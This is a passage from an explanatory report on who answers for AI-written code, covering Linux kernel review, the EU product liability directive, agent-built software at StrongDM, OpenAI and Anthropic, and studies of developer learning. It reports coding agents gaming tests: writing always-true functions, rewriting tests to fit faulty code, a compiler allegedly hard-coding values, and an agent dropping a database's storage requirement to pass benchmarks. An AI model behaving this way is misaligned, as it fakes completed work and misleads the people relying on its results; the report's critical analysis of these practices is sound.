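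Maintainers lack time. One reviewer stopped reviewing memory-management code because poor AI-generated patches took up so many hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Kernel developers have responded partly with more AI. According to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, a bot called Sashiko now reviews patches, Meta's models do some of this work too, and several models are run on each patch to weed out invented problems. This may catch bugs that a tired maintainer would miss, but it could also tempt submitters to skip their own review and wait for the bot's.

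Even an expert with time to spare can sign faulty code. In October Torvalds posted patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. Under his direction, the agent Claude Code had written the implementation and tests and reviewed the code, while Torvalds ran the speed measurements himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, but in this case the protection came from independent reviewers who were free to criticise the most powerful person in the project.

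A senior engineer at Amazon is in a weaker position than a kernel submitter in nearly every way, having neither chosen the task nor watched the agent work. Suppose one senior engineer covers five juniors, each of whom proposes four AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take six hours and 40 minutes a day. If better agents doubled the juniors' output, the senior engineer would have to delay half the changes or approve many after barely reading them. The approver presumably has the formal authority to refuse a change, but each refusal delays a colleague's work, and managers notice delays more readily than prevented outages. If a bad change then gets through, the approver may take the blame, much as Elish's pilots did.

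The rule looks better for juniors. An engineer who has to explain a change to a senior colleague has a reason to understand it first. The senior may also know things that are not in the code, such as which other services the change would break.

### What a signature achieves when review is thin

A signature is useful even if nobody reads the code properly, because it identifies someone to ask. When a kernel change causes trouble, the history shows who submitted it and which maintainers passed it on. Any of them may remember why the code was written that way or know who else is affected, while an AI agent's session may be gone by then. However, a signer who never understood the patch can't explain it.

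Signing also deters some careless submissions. A developer who works on the kernel for years depends on maintainers' goodwill, and can quickly lose it by sending them a patch full of invented details. Losing that goodwill matters much less to someone who wants a single accepted patch to put on a CV. With those submitters, the rule is useful mainly because it lets maintainers reject a patch unread. Otherwise, a patch that took two minutes to generate could take a maintainer an hour to review.

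These effects are hard to measure. The reviewer's resignation suggests that the rules have not stopped the flood of submissions, and because the agents keep improving, it would be hard to tell whether a signature requirement had changed the number of bad patches. At Amazon, deterrence works differently because the signer is an employee. Fear of blame may make senior engineers more careful, or it may lead them to approve only changes that look familiar. Amazon loses the sales from an outage no matter who approved the change, so the signature mainly determines which employee has to explain the outage.

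## The European Union's product liability law for software

The European Union is about to change the law that decides who pays when a faulty software update causes a customer's house to burn down. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 made the start one day earlier.

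Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. If nobody read the code, the court doesn't have to decide whether that was negligent.

### Who pays when an update starts a fire

Suppose a company sells a home heating controller in 2027 and updates its software in January 2028. A coding agent wrote the update, which passed its tests, and no employee read the code. The new code treats a missing temperature reading as zero degrees. When the sensor in one house loses its connection overnight, the controller runs an electric heater at full power until it starts a fire. The fire destroys the kitchen and puts the owner in hospital with burns.

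Article 4 of the directive counts software as a product. This applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, according to the recitals (numbered explanations of the articles) in a slightly earlier text of the same law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The owner could therefore claim even if the faulty code ran on the company's servers.

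The company is the manufacturer, a term that covers anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The owner could still claim against the company if it had hired a contractor whose agent wrote the update. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the owner can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the firm that stored and dispatched the controller is liable. A shop is liable only if it fails to identify one of these businesses, or its own supplier, within a month of the owner's request.

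The employee who approved the release is not on this list, though that person may still take the blame inside the company. People who sell their own software are manufacturers themselves. Developers who give an app away can still be liable if they supply it as part of a commercial activity. Januschewsky (2026), a communications specialist who builds tools with Claude Code and will soon test an app with outside users, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small businesses that make software.

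Free and open-source software is exempt when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If the controller runs on Linux and a volunteer's kernel patch causes the fire, the volunteer is not liable, but the company that built Linux into its product is. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software. It also ends if the supplier takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

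### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the general public could expect, taking into account how people would foreseeably use the product and which other products they would connect to it. If customers commonly connect heaters that don't switch themselves off, it won't help the company much to argue that a better heater would have done so. A warning in the manual also doesn't make a dangerous product safe.

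A defect in this sense is different from a failure to meet the specification. A controller that warms the house ten minutes late has a bug, but it normally endangers nobody. An update can also meet its specification and still be defective, for example if the specification's author forgot that sensors can lose their connection. The test is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Which losses the directive covers

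The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The old law excluded property damage below €500, but the new one has no minimum.

| Loss from the fire | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The owner's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| The kitchen | Yes |
| The controller itself | No |
| A laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
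| The cost of recovering family photos from the laptop | Yes |
| The cost of recovering work files from the same laptop | No |
| Stock belonging to the shop next door | No |
| The shop's lost sales | No |

Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The shop may still have a claim in negligence, which the directive does not affect.

The directive's biggest omission for software is purely financial loss. The owner can recover wages lost through injury, but a bank customer who loses savings to the faulty transfer function could recover nothing under the directive, because they have suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. The bank might still owe them the money under its contract or other laws. The directive doesn't cover privacy breaches either. Its recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it, so people whose passport numbers leaked from an app built on Lovable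 would have to rely on data protection law.

### How the owner could prove the case

Under Article 10, the owner must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is hard for someone who has never seen the code, and harder if the fire destroyed the controller.

Article 9 therefore lets the owner ask the court to make the company disclose evidence. The owner must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps a report that traces the fire to the heater and a phone notification showing that the update arrived the day before. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present complex evidence in a form that others can easily understand, which might mean that someone at the company has to work out what the code does for the first time.

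The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction. A controller that heats a room all night until something catches fire looks similar, but the owner would have to show that the controller did this. If the owner establishes a defect, and such defects typically cause that kind of damage, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

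A further presumption helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because the case is technically complex. They then need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Parliament and Council had AI products partly in mind, and a claimant can benefit without explaining how an AI system works. But the heating controller may contain no AI, only ordinary code that an AI system wrote. An expert can read and test that code, so a court might decide that the owner's difficulties are no worse than in any other software case.

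The company can rebut all these presumptions, but to do so it will probably need somebody who understands the update.

### Why "the AI wrote it" is not a defence

Article 11 lists the defences, and using AI to write the code is not one of them. Showing that a product was safe when it left the factory can protect the maker of a kettle that somebody damages later, but it doesn't protect the company if the controller's defect comes from software within the company's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

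The company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. This defence would fail because a test with the sensor disconnected would have exposed the fault. Better checking tools should make the defence harder to use, because a company can't easily call a fault undiscoverable if a solver would have found it in minutes. Proof that the update met its specification would not be a defence by itself, though it might help show that the fire had another cause.

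A company can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the controller safe. If an intruder uses the unpatched vulnerability to overheat the house and causes a fire, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when sold. The intruder's part in the fire doesn't reduce what the company owes the owner. But an owner who carelessly ignored an available update may get less compensation, or none.

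It is less clear which rules cover a controller sold in 2024. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. An update that lets the controller run electric heaters for the first time might qualify. A small change to save energy probably would not, even if it contained the same bug. The owner's claim would then fall under the 1985 rules, which let the manufacturer argue that the defect arose after the sale.

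### Could the owner claim against the AI company?

The owner might want to claim against the company that supplied the coding agent, especially if the controller company has gone bankrupt. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. The owner could argue that the AI company manufactured a component, because the code its agent wrote is part of the controller, even though the agent itself is not.

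The AI company has some good defences. The recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. The AI company could also argue that the controller company wrote the update and used the AI as a tool, like a compiler. A component manufacturer can escape liability if the defect came from the instructions it received, and a request that never mentioned missing readings might count as such instructions.

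The owner could instead claim that the agent was a defective product. The AI company would probably answer that it told customers to check the agent's work, so nobody had a right to expect faultless code. But warnings don't make a defective product safe, and the controller company's failure to check wouldn't reduce what the AI company owed the owner. The owner would still have to show that the agent was less safe than the public could expect, which is much harder than making the case against the controller company. No court has yet applied the directive to these questions.

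The controller company has more reason to pursue the AI company, because Article 14 lets a business that has paid an injured person seek money from others who are also liable. The contract between the two companies may affect that claim, though it can't limit what either owes the owner. Article 12 expressly lets a small software supplier and the manufacturer using its component agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the supplier. The large AI companies are too big to use that provision, so the effect of their contract terms would depend on national law.

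### Which records would help

The owner should keep the remains of the controller, the fire report, proof of purchase and any messages about the update. The company needs to know which version of the code was running in that house and what the controller recorded that night. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to find out now where they keep information on design, testing, cybersecurity and updates, and how quickly they could collect and explain it. For an agent-written update, this information would presumably include the original request, the agent's session log, the test results and the release approval.

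Some of these records could cause the company to lose the case. The session log might show that the agent had flagged missing readings as a risk and that nobody replied. If the company withholds the log, the court will presume a defect. If it never saved the log, the outcome is less certain, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A company might therefore be tempted to keep as few records as possible, but it would then have little evidence to rebut the owner's expert. The court will also presume a defect if the product lacks logging required by law.

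### Progress in the member states

The EU's product liability directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Most looked likely to be late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

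Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

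The European Commission can act against countries that are late in adopting the directive, starting with a letter that gives them two months to reply, but this does little for an injured person in the meantime. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law, so an Austrian owner might have to rely on the old rules. National courts should interpret those rules in line with the directive where the wording allows.

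### Security duties and a withdrawn directive

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets security duties for connected products like the heating controller. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, avoid selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Under its original timetable, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act applies directly, but countries still need laws to administer it. A German parliamentary committee approved a draft law for this in October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

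The Act doesn't compensate victims, but a company's breach of it could help them in court. If an intruder caused the fire through a security hole that the Act required the company to close, the court could presume that the product was defective. That presumption wouldn't apply to the missing temperature reading, because the broken rule has to be one that protects against the risk in question.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault when an AI system caused harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted the rules to cover testing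 and development as well. The product liability directive generally doesn't cover those stages, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

### How the United States differs

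The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product liability law is mainly state law, and courts have often been reluctant to treat software on its own as a product. Suppliers usually license software "as is", and contract law generally lets them disclaim implied warranties and cap damages.

EU and US law may differ little in the case of the fire, because most US states make the manufacturer of a defective device strictly liable for injuries, and a disclaimer rarely defeats such a claim. They differ more for an app with no physical device attached. When a failure causes only financial loss, contracts matter a great deal in both the EU and the US. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves clients to bear the losses from an AI agent, and notes that the EU directive would not cover lost money either.

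### Objections from both sides

Businesses worry that the rules on evidence will bring many more lawsuits, and the legal blog Inside Privacy also expects more claims. Some of these will come from people who had a good case before but could not prove it, so an increase isn't necessarily a fault. A more serious complaint is that nobody knows exactly when a claimant's difficulties become "excessive", and countries may interpret the word differently. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than the directive, so a claim might succeed in Helsinki and fail in Berlin on the same facts. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's progress report, warns that differences between the national drafts may encourage forum shopping, where claimants choose the country whose rules suit them best. Published appeal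 judgments should narrow these differences, but that will take years.

The directive bans any cap on what developers owe, so a small developer who sells a cheap app could in principle face a claim for the loss of a whole house. Insurance is the obvious answer, at least where insurers offer it at a price a small business can afford. A cap would leave part of the loss with the injured person, who had even less control over the code than the developer.

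Consumer advocates think the directive does too little. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argued during the drafting that producers should carry the burden of proof. The recitals reject a full reversal as unfair to manufacturers and instead support a lower standard of proof in difficult cases. That seems a reasonable compromise for the fire, provided the owner can afford an expert to start the case.

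Under strict liability, a company that reads every line of its code is as liable for a house fire caused by its software as one that reads none, but the careful company should cause fewer fires. Suppose checking an update costs €20,000 and cuts the chance of a €3 million claim from 1% to 0.2%. The check reduces expected claims by €24,000, so it is worth doing, whether a person reads the code or a tool tests it. If the update could cause customers only financial losses, the directive would add nothing to these savings.

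## Software that no person reads: StrongDM, OpenAI and the Claude C compiler

If a company is liable for its software whether or not anyone reads the code, it may decide to spend its money on other checks. In February 2026, OpenAI and the security company StrongDM each described software that agents wrote entirely, with little or no human review. Anthropic described a compiler made in much the same way. These teams put most of their effort into the harness, the tests, tools and instructions around an agent.

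### Scenarios the agents can't see

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's internal systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues formed a team that would write no code by hand. The rules McCarthy published in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) forbid people to write or review the code. He added that a team had room for improvement if it spent less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

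The agents didn't get very far until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true". In access software, such a function might pass a test that checks whether an authorised employee can log in, but also let in everybody else. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

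The team therefore moved much of the checking out of the agents' reach. Its process runs roughly like this:

1. People describe in ordinary language what the software must do, and agents write it.
2. The team collects scenarios, each of which follows a user through a complete task. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code can't see them.
3. Simulated users carry out the scenarios many times.
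4. A language model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user.
5. The agents keep changing the code until the results are good enough.

A scenario might follow a new accountant who asks for access to a spreadsheet, receives it, and loses it when they leave the company. Hiding scenarios comes from machine learning, where researchers keep some examples out of a model's training to check that it hasn't just memorised the answers. Hiding them works less well if the agents learn in detail why the code failed each hidden scenario, because they can then gradually fit the code to the scenarios.

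McCarthy uses "satisfaction" to mean the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. An average like this can hide a serious fault. If 970 of 1,000 attempts succeed, but in all of the other 30 a dismissed employee keeps access, the product has failed at its main job.

StrongDM's software also has to work with outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and set off their defences against abuse, so the agents built imitations. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it build a program that responded in the same way. The team then aimed to make the imitation fully compatible with the popular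 software libraries that other programs use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each imitation with the live service until it stops finding differences. This misses any behaviour that nobody thought to compare, and an imitation can go out of date when the real service changes.

StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to an AI model's weights, the millions of numbers that people can't usefully read and so judge by what the model does. But people can read code, and they can miss serious flaws if they don't. If an agent left in a password that opened every account, no scenario would reveal it unless a simulated user happened to type that password.

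McCarthy doesn't give the size of the main product or the number of defects that reached customers. The team released a supporting program of about 32,000 lines. It also released a coding agent as three documents with no code, which other people's agents can use to build it. Willison was impressed by the simulated services but thought security software was the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. He also calculated that the suggested spending would add about $20,000 a month to the cost of each engineer.

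### A million lines at OpenAI

OpenAI's team started with an empty project in late August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything in it. Lopopolo reports in *Harness engineering* (2026) that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the agents in producing about 1,500 merged pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though there was no hand-written version to compare it with.

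People could review pull requests but didn't have to. A million lines in five months is about 6,700 lines a day, including weekends. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need more than 13 hours to read one day's output.

For each change, an engineer describes the task. Codex writes the code, reviews it, asks other agents for reviews and revises until the change passes every review. It often merges the result itself. To check its work, Codex starts a separate copy of the app, operates it through a browser and reads the logs. An engineer can therefore ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. When fixing a bug, Codex can record videos of the failure and the repaired app, so a person can judge the repair without reading the code.

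The team first put all its guidance for the agents in one large file. The file left less room for the task, soon went out of date, and contained so many rules that the agents missed important ones. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines, which points to a folder of design documents, plans and quality grades. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to each other correctly, and one agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code. Agents can't see decisions that people make in a chat or keep in their heads, so the team has to record those too. The documents also help anyone who later needs to understand the program, although agents wrote them as well as the code, so they may contain mistakes.

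The engineers also required the program to follow a set structure. Each area of the product has the same layers, from basic data types through storage and business logic to the screens that users see. Dependencies can run in only one direction, so code that stores data can't rely on code that draws a button. A linter, a program that checks code against rules without running it, rejects any change that breaks this order, and its error message explains how to fix it. These rules make it easier to find the right part of a large program and limit how much of the program a bad change can affect. But the faulty transfer function would pass them all if it were in the correct layer, so they don't establish that the code is right.

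Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the existing code, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose small corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in under a minute.

Few checks can block a merge, because Lopopolo considers mistakes easy to fix and waiting wasteful. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. That saves time when the fault is in the test, but an intermittent failure may be the only sign of a race condition like the one in Torvalds's patches.

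Lopopolo gives no count of defects, and OpenAI sells Codex, so the report is weak evidence about quality. It is more useful as a description of the work a team must do before agents can work largely alone. Lopopolo admits that nobody yet knows whether the design of a program built this way will stay coherent over several years.

### A C compiler by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux kernel. In two weeks, they wrote about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it could also compile widely used databases such as SQLite and PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

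Each agent repeatedly chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file so that the others would pick something else, made the change and merged it with the others' work. No person or agent assigned the tasks. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the harness, because an agent with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. When the agents began to break old features while adding new ones, he introduced stricter automatic checks on every change. He also kept the tests' output short so that it didn't crowd out the information the agents needed.

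The Linux kernel was harder because building it was a single huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were most of them, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay outside the selection. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

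Most software projects have nothing like GCC to compare with. A team writing a new payroll system has no trusted version to check it against, unless the system is replacing an old one that does the same job.

Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC does with none. It relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

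### Did the compiler only learn its tests?

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura criticised the compiler as designed to pass tests rather than to be correct. He wrote that it hard-codes values to satisfy the tests and will fail on programs unlike those it was tested with. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, came to a similar view after studying the source code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the compiler a competent textbook implementation but thought several design choices served the tests at the expense of general solutions.

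John Regehr's research group makes two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to expose faults in compilers. In earlier results posted on GitHub, the Claude C compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen again, cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked Codex to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 more programs from each tool. By a common statistical rule, its true failure rate on such random programs is therefore very probably below 3 in 200,000.

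Regehr notes that the compiler could have been too specialised for its original tests to be repaired this way. But 11 fixes were enough, so de Moura's prediction that it would not generalise looks too strong, at least for the valid programs these tools generate, which use only part of the language.

A C compiler must also reject certain invalid programs, and the charge fits better there. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler missed many such errors, including two declarations of the same name in one place. The blog suggests that this is because the model learned from code that compiles, which contains few of these errors. The tests probably contributed too. Carlini describes checking that the compiler could build working programs, which gives an agent little reason to make it reject faulty ones.

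Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the compiler's manual, contains the closest thing to an answer from the compiler's author. Its only paragraph written by a human advises people not to use the code, because "None of it has been validated for correctness." This warning concedes de Moura's main point but does not address the claim about hard-coded values. De Moura proposes mathematical proof as the remedy.

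Regehr didn't read the compiler either, and says he doesn't know whether Codex's repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work. But he noticed when Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler for an invalid test program, and he threw that work away.

### A faster database that stored nothing

On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin wrote that he read none of his agents' code, because not reading it was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Seemann quotes his list of "extreme constraints", which includes several kinds of test, quality measurements and mutation testing. In mutation testing, a tool puts small faults into a program and checks whether the tests notice. For example, it might change "less than" to "greater than" in the transfer function. If every test still passed, the tests would be too weak. Martin said these constraints gave him very high confidence in the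 code.

Mutation testing can show that tests don't properly check what the code does, but it is much worse at revealing a requirement missing from both the code and the tests. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests but was useless.

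Evidently, those tests didn't properly check that the data was still there afterwards. Hiding them from the agent would not have helped, because that only stops an agent from copying the answers and can't check a requirement nobody included. A reader who knew what a database was for might well have noticed that the code that saved the data was missing. A test that restarts the database and looks for old records would also have caught the problem, but only if somebody had thought to write it.

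Seemann writes that by October, Martin had "walked back on his harness use". This suggests that Martin had pulled back from his elaborate constraints, but not necessarily that he had gone back to reading every line.

### What became of the projects

Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, as Ordman (2026) announced in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, announced an approval system for software factories. A person must use a physical key to approve an agent's risky steps, such as releasing software to customers, according to Yubico (2026). This gives a company a record of who approved a release, though the approver may know nothing about the code. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion, which works on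 software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to a speaker's biography on the conference site Sched.

The C compiler improved after the first report. By April, according to its manual, it no longer needed GCC's help by default, had built more than 150 further projects, and had compiled PostgreSQL, which then passed all 237 of its regression tests. The warning against using it remained. Carlini has since worked on a problem much like the database's. In December he and three colleagues published Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), about faults that break a program's unwritten rules without causing the failures that automated tools detect. They tried four ways of using language models to find such faults, and the simplest worked best.

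Lopopolo didn't name OpenAI's product, so outsiders can't easily follow its later history. Companies now sell agents that review other agents' work. In November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, as Smith reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026).

### What reading adds

The best argument for not reading the code is how much work a small team can then do. Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) describes a team that relies on many layers of automatic checks, which cost it more than the AI does. The team merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November. That month it made four urgent changes to the live product, only one of which repaired a defect. One urgent repair is very few for so many changes, but the count leaves out defects that nobody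 noticed or that could wait.

Defenders of the practice also point out that review was never perfect. Seemann accepts this, but cites research suggesting that review is one of the more effective ways to find bugs. A check that misses many faults can still be worth having if it finds some that other checks miss. Suppose a program has 100 faults and its tests find 90. A reader who finds five of the remaining ten halves the number that reach users. More tests by the same agent might find almost none of the ten if they rest on the same misunderstanding.

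Whether those five faults justify the reader's time depends on the damage they could do. Lopopolo's preference for quick corrections makes sense for an internal product whose users can report a broken page and wait an hour for a fix. It makes much less sense for StrongDM's access controls, because a company can repair the fault that let an intruder in, but the intruder still knows what they saw. The compiler was an experiment that its makers told people not to use, so its faults did little harm.

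Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that regulation isn't ready for it. The new EU directive makes regulation readier than this suggests for injuries and damaged property. It is harder to deal with a fault that an agent can't repair, because somebody may then have to understand a million lines of code that nobody has read. Experiments have begun to measure how much understanding people lose when AI writes their code.

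People can also choose to read only part of the code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website about OpenAI's report, argues that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most. At StrongDM, that could mean reading the code that grants and removes access, along with the scenarios that test it, and leaving the settings pages to the agents.

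## Experiments on how well people understand and review AI-written code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a programmer's main product is the understanding of the program they build while writing it, which he called a "theory", and that the code is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why it is written that way. They can also see how a new requirement fits with what the program already does.

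One of Naur's examples was a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend. They had the complete code, long design notes and access to the original authors. But several of their main proposals ignored features that the notes discussed at length, and would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. The original authors spotted this at once and suggested easy alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the original authors' help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it useless.

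Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. This becomes clear when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought new programmers could never recover the theory from code and documents alone, and would usually do better to rewrite the program.

By that standard, software that agents write and nobody reads is dead from the start. It should work well enough until its users need something new, then decay as agents add patches that don't fit. OpenAI's program is a partial exception, because its engineers chose its layers and rules and so hold some of its theory. Agents could also rewrite a dead program with little effort, but that wouldn't give people its theory, which Naur argued they gain by writing the program themselves.

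Naur based his view on cases he had seen or heard about from colleagues. He complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods with controlled experiments, and nobody had tested his own view that way either.

Recent writers call the missing understanding a debt, after Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor, which compared releasing immature code to borrowing money that must be repaid. "Cognitive debt" often means a team's loss of shared understanding. "Comprehension debt" is the gap between what the code does and what developers understand of it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) applies "comprehension debt" to individuals, while *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) applies it to teams. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines the debt as not understanding a system well enough to do a particular task on it, so a script that nobody ever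 needs to change would create no debt.

The metaphor combines three separate claims: people learn less when AI writes the code, they miss more errors, and the code becomes harder to change. The claim about learning has the strongest experimental support. There is less evidence on missed errors, and the most direct experiment on changing the code found no harm.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial by Anthropic, tested what developers learn when AI helps them with something new. The 52 participants had programmed in Python for over a year but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant that could produce complete, correct solutions.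 Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a person most needs when supervising an agent. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned from their own mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

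The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Results also varied a great deal with how people used it:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
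| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so we can't conclude from the table that asking would have helped the others. Copying the assistant's code out by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

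The main comparison is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. They also used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less from the user. An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this. In it, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

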